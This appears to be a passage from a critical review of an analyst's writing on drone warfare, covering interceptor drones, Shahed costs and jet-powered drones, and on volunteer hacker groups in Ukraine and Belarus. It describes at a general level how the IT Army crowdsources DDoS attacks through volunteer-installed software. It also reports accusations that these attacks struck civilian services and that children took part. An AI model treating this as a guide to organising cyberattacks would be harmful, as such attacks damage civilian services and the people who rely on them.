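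NATO risks buying drones at the expense of artillery and other heavy weapons. In *Heavy NATO Drone Investment Could Play Into Russian Hands, Analyst Warns*, Osborne reports a think tank's warning that drones cannot replace traditional firepower. Kirichenko partly agrees, writing in his report that industrial capacity and raw firepower still matter in trench warfare. Richer NATO countries may not face Ukraine's shortage of shells, so Ukraine's mix of weapons may not be right for them.

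In a 2026 article for CEPA, he still argued that NATO was learning too slowly. Armin Papperger, head of the German arms maker Rheinmetall, had dismissed Ukraine's methods as playing with Lego. Kirichenko replied that simple systems could have a major effect if an army adapted them continuously and used enough of them. He pointed to the war in Iran, where the United States had reportedly lost 16 Reaper drones costing up to $30 million each.

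### Interceptors for Europe and Taiwan

Kirichenko's most specific recommendation is that Europe and Taiwan buy interceptor drones. He made the case in *Drone Interceptors Are Now a Priority for Europe* (2025), a commentary for the Pacific Forum, a think tank in Honolulu. Russian drones had entered Polish airspace that September, and European governments were asking Ukrainian firms for help.

His argument is mainly about cost. He wrote that no country can keep firing missiles worth hundreds of thousands of dollars at a Geran, Russia's version of the Shahed, worth "only a few thousand". That price is too low by his own reporting for CEPA that same autumn, in which an engineer told him that armed Shaheds cost $30,000–60,000 and unarmed decoys $2,000–10,000. His argument still holds, because a missile costs several times as much as an armed Shahed. But neither article gives the price of an interceptor,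 which a government would need to know before choosing one.

Ukraine's top general, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said interceptors brought down more than 70% of the Shaheds they were sent against. Kirichenko argues that interceptors will need more autonomy to maintain that rate. Russia had started fitting its drones with sensors and rear-facing cameras to detect and dodge interceptors, and Shipovich pointed out that Ukraine could not find 700 operators to meet 700 drones in one night.

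Kirichenko expects Taiwan to face mass drone attacks from the first hours of a Chinese invasion, and wants it to build up production beforehand. Serhii Kuzan, a former adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, recommended combining cheap interceptors with electronic warfare, mobile teams and conventional air defence. Kirichenko acknowledges that some lessons from Ukraine don't apply to Taiwan, but doesn't say which.

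Jet-powered Shaheds have since weakened the case for the 2025 interceptors. Goncharuk had already warned Kirichenko that jet engines and greater altitude let Shaheds get past many Ukrainian defences. Rushton (2026) reported in *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* that by August 2026 Russia was using jet-powered Shaheds heavily against Kyiv and Ukraine was looking for new interceptors. The Strategist's August article mentions faster models with AI guidance for the final approach. In *Russia’s jet drones pose a security threat far beyond Ukraine*, Baratz (2026) expects other countries to face the jets eventually. That supports Kirichenko's advice to prepare, but a country that stocked up on the 2025 models could find many of them too slow.

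### Volunteer hackers

Kirichenko's writing on cyber operations compares the Belarusian Cyber Partisans and the IT Army, which work against Russia in very different ways. The Cyber Partisans formed after the disputed 2020 election and want to bring down President Alyaksandr Lukashenka. They had only a few dozen carefully vetted members when he described them for CEPA in 2024. They break into networks and stay there quietly to collect information, some of which they pass to Ukraine. Shortly before the full-scale invasion, they hacked the Belarusian railways to hinder Russian troop movements. The IT Army accepts volunteers from anywhere and relies mainly on distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood their targets with traffic.

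In 2024 he reported that the groups had tried to talk but were not working together. *In the digital shadows, Belarusian cyber partisans unnerve Lukashenka* (Kirichenko, 2025) reports that by May 2025 both said they were open to working together. That article also shows the risk of relying on interviews. The Partisans' spokeswoman said they had leaked 40,000 messages sent to the Belarusian KGB's website, which exposed dozens of recruited agents. An outside expert credited them with exposing more than 40,000 informants. Kirichenko printed both figures without explaining the difference.

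*Ukraine's IT Army is Waging a Crowdsourced Cyber War Against Russia* (Small Wars Journal, 2025) is his main recent article on the group. Volunteers install a program that adds their computers to a shared network, and the IT Army directs the network's traffic at a target. The group claims to have taken Moscow's largest internet provider offline for ten days and to have disabled Russian security cameras during Ukrainian drone strikes on refineries. Kirichenko thinks its main problem is persuading ordinary people to join, because casual supporters have drifted away and social networks ban appeals for cyberattacks.

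He wrote in 2025 that Ukraine's cyber forces were "as effective as ever", which is hard to verify. The IT Army itself supplied the estimate that it had done more than $1 billion of damage. Kirichenko's regular source is a technology entrepreneur called Ted who handles the group's press relations, according to The Record's *How Ukraine’s volunteer hackers have created a ‘coordinated machine’ around low-level attacks*. Even Ted told the Kyiv Post in 2025 that Russia's defences were much harder to break than in 2022. Russian officials and security firms do report large increases in DDoS attacks, but their figures often cover all hackers, not just the IT Army.

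The legal objections are more serious. *The IT Army of Ukraine* (2022), an early report, accused the group of indiscriminately attacking civilian services, including online pharmacies and food delivery. Kirichenko acknowledged such criticism in his 2023 article for CEPA, but wrote that the group chose targets that supported the war and did not aim to make life worse for ordinary Russians. He suggested that Taiwan and other small democracies could copy the model. CSIS's *The IT Army of Ukraine* describes another risk of doing so, which is that thousands of volunteers acquire attack tools they could later use for other purposes. One technology expert told the Kyiv Post that his children, aged 13 and 11, regularly took part in the attacks.
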